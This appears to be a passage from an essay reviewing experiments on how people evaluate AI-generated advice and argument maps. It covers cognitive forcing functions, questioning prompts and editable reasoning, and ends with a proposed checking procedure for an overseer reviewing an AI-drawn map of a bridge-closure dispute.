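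Recent experiments with AI sources give mixed results. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how labels affect people's judgments of fallacies. People trusted comments labelled as human-written significantly more than those labelled as AI-written, and familiarity with AI systems didn't seem to reduce the labels' influence. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it carried an expert's label than when it carried none. This shows that people favour advice attributed to an expert, but not necessarily that they distrust AI.

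*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found no effect of perceived source on credibility ratings. Participants read health dialogues written by an AI system and said who they thought was talking. About 62% recognised that AI was involved and 28% thought both speakers were human. The two groups gave the dialogues almost identical ratings, 4.11 and 4.18.

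Even where people trust an AI system less, they don't necessarily read its arguments more critically. A distrustful reader might reject everything, or skim. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people given wrong AI answers to entrance-exam problems accepted about half of them, which is not how people usually treat an opponent. Nobody seems to have repeated the swap experiment with an AI system as the supposed author. Until someone does, the safest guess is that most readers treat an AI system as an adviser and examine its argument closely only when they already have a different answer in mind, as some of Graphionale's users did.

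### The builder's attachment

A builder might defend a map the way the participants defended their first answers. Someone who has drawn the haulier's 40 minutes as an objection to closing the bridge may be slow to see that it belongs under the reason about the other route. If so, building a map would make errors in its structure harder to find, even if it made the builder better at mapping the next argument, as drawing diagrams seemed to do for the students at Carnegie Mellon.

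But mapping somebody else's argument differs from arguing for one's own answer. If an overseer maps an AI system's case for closing the bridge while privately thinking it should stay open, the theory would predict that she'll look hard for faults in the case. She might become attached to her choice of lines but not to the conclusion, and these experiments can't show which attachment would matter more. The life-expectancy results suggest that people can also become attached to something they didn't make, so an overseer who approves an AI system's map may start to defend it as if she had drawn it.

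Readers who disagree with a correct map have a different problem. Mercier and Sperber discuss an experiment by Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi about a man who buys a horse, sells it at a profit, buys it back for more than he sold it for, and sells it at a profit again. Some people wrongly subtracted the higher price of the second purchase as a loss. Showing them the correct calculation didn't change their minds unless it came with an explanation of that mistake. Mercier and Sperber reply that there was no group discussion, and that people's own calculations already contained the correct one plus an extra step. A finished map also offers no discussion, and its author had no reason to include a box about a mistake only the reader has made.

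*Socratrees* (2018), a paper on argument tools for lay users, notes that people are better at evaluating others' arguments than at producing their own. Builders can't easily get that advantage on their own maps, because researchers had to deceive participants to produce it, and about half of the participants noticed. Two overseers could get it without deception if they each mapped the same text, reached different conclusions, and then checked each other's maps.

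## Giving the reader part of the building to do

Having two overseers map the same text and check each other's work takes a lot of time. It would take less if an AI system drew most of the map and left one overseer to make a few of the author's decisions, such as what the conclusion should be or which premise is missing. Researchers have tried several arrangements of this kind since 2021, but only the Galway students, who filled in blank boxes, worked with an argument map. The experiments from before 2025 used scripted advice or older AI systems, so their effects may be larger or smaller for people reading a current model's output.

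### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement that had few, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested the swap and was right three times out of four. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

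Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others first had to give their own answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues call these requirements "cognitive forcing functions", meaning devices that interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after a hurdle |
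|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The hurdles lowered over-trust by 16 points, but people who got a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all the questions did not change, so the hurdles must have hurt when the suggestion was right. The averages imply that in those cases people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

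Of the three hurdles, only answering first has the reader make one of a map author's decisions, which is what to put in the top box. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the hurdles and report them together, so there is no separate figure for answering first. If waiting 30 seconds really works as well, the benefit may come mainly from the pause rather than from having an answer of one's own.

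People rated the designs with hurdles as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that people prefer the designs that protect them least comes from correlations. People who did well when the system's suggestions were wrong tended to rate it lower, but someone who catches the system making mistakes has good reason to like it less. The experiment didn't compare how long the designs took, though people who answer first have to do the whole task before getting any help.

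Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. On some tasks, people may also not over-trust AI much to begin with. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a 2024 experiment on estimating the probability that someone was guilty, only 25 of 150 people went along with a wrong AI assessment.

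### Working out the conclusion from the reasons

An AI system can also show its reasons and withhold its conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether this helps people learn. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact, the first without help, the second with help and the third without help again.

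The scores are the fraction of the possible improvement that people made. Someone who goes from 60% correct to 70% has gained 10 of a possible 40 points and scores 0.25.

| Help on the middle question | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None, only "Correct" or "Not quite" | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Suggestion and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Own answer, then suggestion and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
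| Explanation without a suggestion | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Each kind of help was tested in a separate experiment with over 200 people, so it should be compared with the unaided questions in the same experiment. All three kinds helped people decide at the time. Only people who had to work out the answer from the explanation learned significantly more than people without help, and a replication with new participants found the same. Answering first produced no measurable learning, although Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to.

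The experiment measured whether people remembered a fact for a few minutes, whereas mapping courses aim to teach a lasting skill. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in the successful design and to the answer in the others, so some of the learning may have come from where people looked. Because the AI system was always right, the experiment did not test over-trust. In a similar result with newer systems, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI system made people less likely to believe false claims but left them with no lasting skill at judging new ones.

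The equivalent on an argument map would be to leave the top box blank. This would achieve very little with the resident's one-sided map of the bridge dispute, because its five boxes about cracks, noise and another route for lorries leave only one conclusion to write. A reader who writes it may feel that she reached it herself. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the general problem that a system withholding its recommendation still gives reasons only for the option it chose. Leaving the conclusion to the reader makes more sense when the map includes the case for each option.

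Withholding parts of the reasoning can also leave the reader with less to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. Leaving boxes blank in an argument map might therefore make it harder for an overseer to catch errors, even if it helps a student learn.

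### Questions in place of statements

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got explanations from an AI system that was always right, and some got similar information phrased as questions. The people who got questions were best at recognising the flawed statements. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

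In Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, participants judged a statement that cited one player stabbing another after losing at Counter-Strike as proof that violent video games cause aggression. About half thought it was logically correct. When the system instead asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive, about 70% spotted the overgeneralisation.

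A question like that leaves the reader to judge whether a reason on the map really supports the claim it is linked to. But the AI system still chooses which link to ask about, and the question nearly gives away the answer. This is harmless if the system is always right, but it could just as easily ask a pointed question about a sound inference. Readers who have learned to take its questions as signs of flaws would then reject that inference.

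*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes two cases in which well-meant questions went wrong for people designing a metal bracket with AI tools. One user had set up the forces on the bracket correctly, but changed them for the worse after an agent asked what would happen if they were wrong. Another had made a mistake, and explaining the reasoning behind it when the agent asked only made the user surer of it. Danry told the journalist Adam Conner-Simons that choosing between telling and asking is "a trade-off between speed and effort".

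Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) let readers choose which step of a plan to examine. They gave 214 people AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, one group picked a step and named an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

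Naming an assumption is close to finding a missing co-premise, which readers in Park and colleagues' experiment usually overlooked. The people who named assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and over-trusted the plans least. But they did significantly better only than the people who asked "what if" questions, who did slightly worse than people given no prompt. The prompts did not significantly change how demanding people found the work, and people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

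When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result seemed to reverse. Naming assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 of what they were without a prompt (p = 0.002). The reversal probably comes from a coding error. The adjusted analysis ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, and it shows people doing better on the plans with errors, although they did worse on them in the raw results. Both would happen if the analysis had predicted inaccurate feedback by mistake. In that case, naming assumptions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, which would make it the most promising of these arrangements for an overseer. Until someone checks the data, the direction of the effect is uncertain.

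### Editing the AI's reasoning

In principle, a reader who can edit a map can revise every decision its author made. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that turns an AI model's reasoning into a tree of topics and subtopics. Readers can add, change or delete boxes, and the model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. Sometimes the system pauses to ask them for information, such as their holiday budget. Unlike the lines on an argument map, which show support, the tree's lines show which topic a point belongs to.

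Sixteen people used Hippo, which shows reasoning as a tree, on one everyday dilemma and an editable text version of the reasoning on another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents who value their independence can no longer manage their money. With the tree, people felt more in control (5.75 against 4.19 out of 7), more aware of the assumptions in the reasoning (6.25 against 4.69) and more confident about their decision (6.06 against 5.06). The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven people felt more cautious about the final answer with the tree than with the text, and seven felt less.

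People rarely edited anything unless the system asked them to. With the text version, only four of the 16 added their own experiences or opinions. One participant knew editing was possible but said, "I don't know where to start." An overseer given an editable argument map would probably accept most of it too. The pauses did get everyone to contribute, but the system chose what to ask about, and one participant took the frequent requests as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

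Rewriting the answer to fit the reader's edits also carries a risk when the reader is an overseer. One participant trusted Hippo's final answer because it would reflect the feedback they had given. If the overseer corrects one box on a map that supports a wrong conclusion, the system might return a tidier argument for the same conclusion, and she might trust it more because she has worked on it.

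The reader can instead build the map and leave the criticism to the AI system. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, propose a system that analyses a person's own reasons for a decision and prompts them to reflect on it. In the bridge example, the overseer would map her case for closing the bridge, and the system might point out that nothing in it connects the cracks to the lorries. If the system is wrong, she gets a bad criticism that she can dismiss, whereas the same mistake in a map drawn by the system might be a premise that she never thinks to question.

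*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a classroom version in which students investigate climate change with an AI assistant that asks for evidence, raises counter-arguments they have missed and refuses to make the decision for them. The researchers also count how often students check the assistant's claims against their sources. It would be useful to count this for overseers too, since a correct final answer doesn't show that anyone checked the claims.

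### A procedure for the bridge

These experiments suggest a procedure for an overseer who receives a finished map, though none of them tested it. Suppose an AI system has produced the resident's map, with five reasons for closing the bridge to lorries and no objections. The overseer also has the letters and the survey that the map is based on.

1. Before opening the map, she writes her own answer to the question of whether to close the bridge to lorries.
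2. She writes the two strongest objections to her answer that she can think of.
3. She opens the map and looks for both objections.
4. If either is missing, she marks where it belongs on the map and checks the letters and the survey for it.

She then judges the claims and lines on the map as any reader would.

Suppose she answers that the town should close the bridge, which is also the map's conclusion. People tend to go easy on arguments they already agree with, so this is when she most needs the objections. She writes that the other route may be much slower, and that something other than lorries may have widened the cracks. Neither objection is on the map. She looks for evidence about the route and finds the haulier's letter about the 40-minute detour. When she tries to add the objection about the cracks, she finds no box to attach it to, and so discovers the missing co-premise that widening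 cracks mean the bridge is overloaded.

If the map had argued for keeping the bridge open, she would have expected to find her two objections among its reasons. So she has something definite to look for whichever side the map takes.

The procedure doesn't help with the map's other faults. Three of its boxes repeat one survey finding, and the neighbours' complaints about noise were about motorbikes. She would have to check those boxes against the sources to discover either fault. The example is also favourable, because her objections happened to match the gaps. An overseer who wrote that local shops might lose trade could search the letters and find nothing. Some objections are missing from a map because they're weak, so a missing objection is a reason to look further, but rejecting the argument on that basis would cause false alarms.

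One way to estimate the extra work is to count steps, where writing a claim, drawing a line, judging a claim or line, and searching for an objection are one step each. If a map has *n* claims below the conclusion, each with its own line, reading it means judging *n* claims and *n* lines, or 2*n* steps. The procedure adds at most seven steps: writing three claims, looking for two objections on the map, and looking for them again in the sources. Building the map means writing *n* + 1 claims, drawing *n* lines and then making the same 2*n* judgments, or 4*n* + 1 steps.

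| Claims below the conclusion | Reading | Procedure | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as on the resident's map | 10 | 17 | 21 |
| 30, as on the smaller Galway maps | 60 | 67 | 121 |

The count is crude, because writing a claim takes longer than judging one, and a builder must also read all the sources. But the procedure adds the same amount of work however large the map is, while the work of building a map grows with its size. This matters because *AI Watchdog* cites research in which, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-trust only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

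The procedure could also backfire by making the overseer resist a map that correctly contradicts the answer she has written down. In the experiments on life expectancy, people held on to an estimate because they believed it was their own. Asking her for two objections to her answer is meant to loosen her attachment to it, but she might just as easily end up defending the objections too. Judging by Gajos and Mamykina's result for answering first, following the procedure is also unlikely to make her a better critic. On a map as small as the resident's, it saves only four steps, so she would lose little by building the whole map herself.
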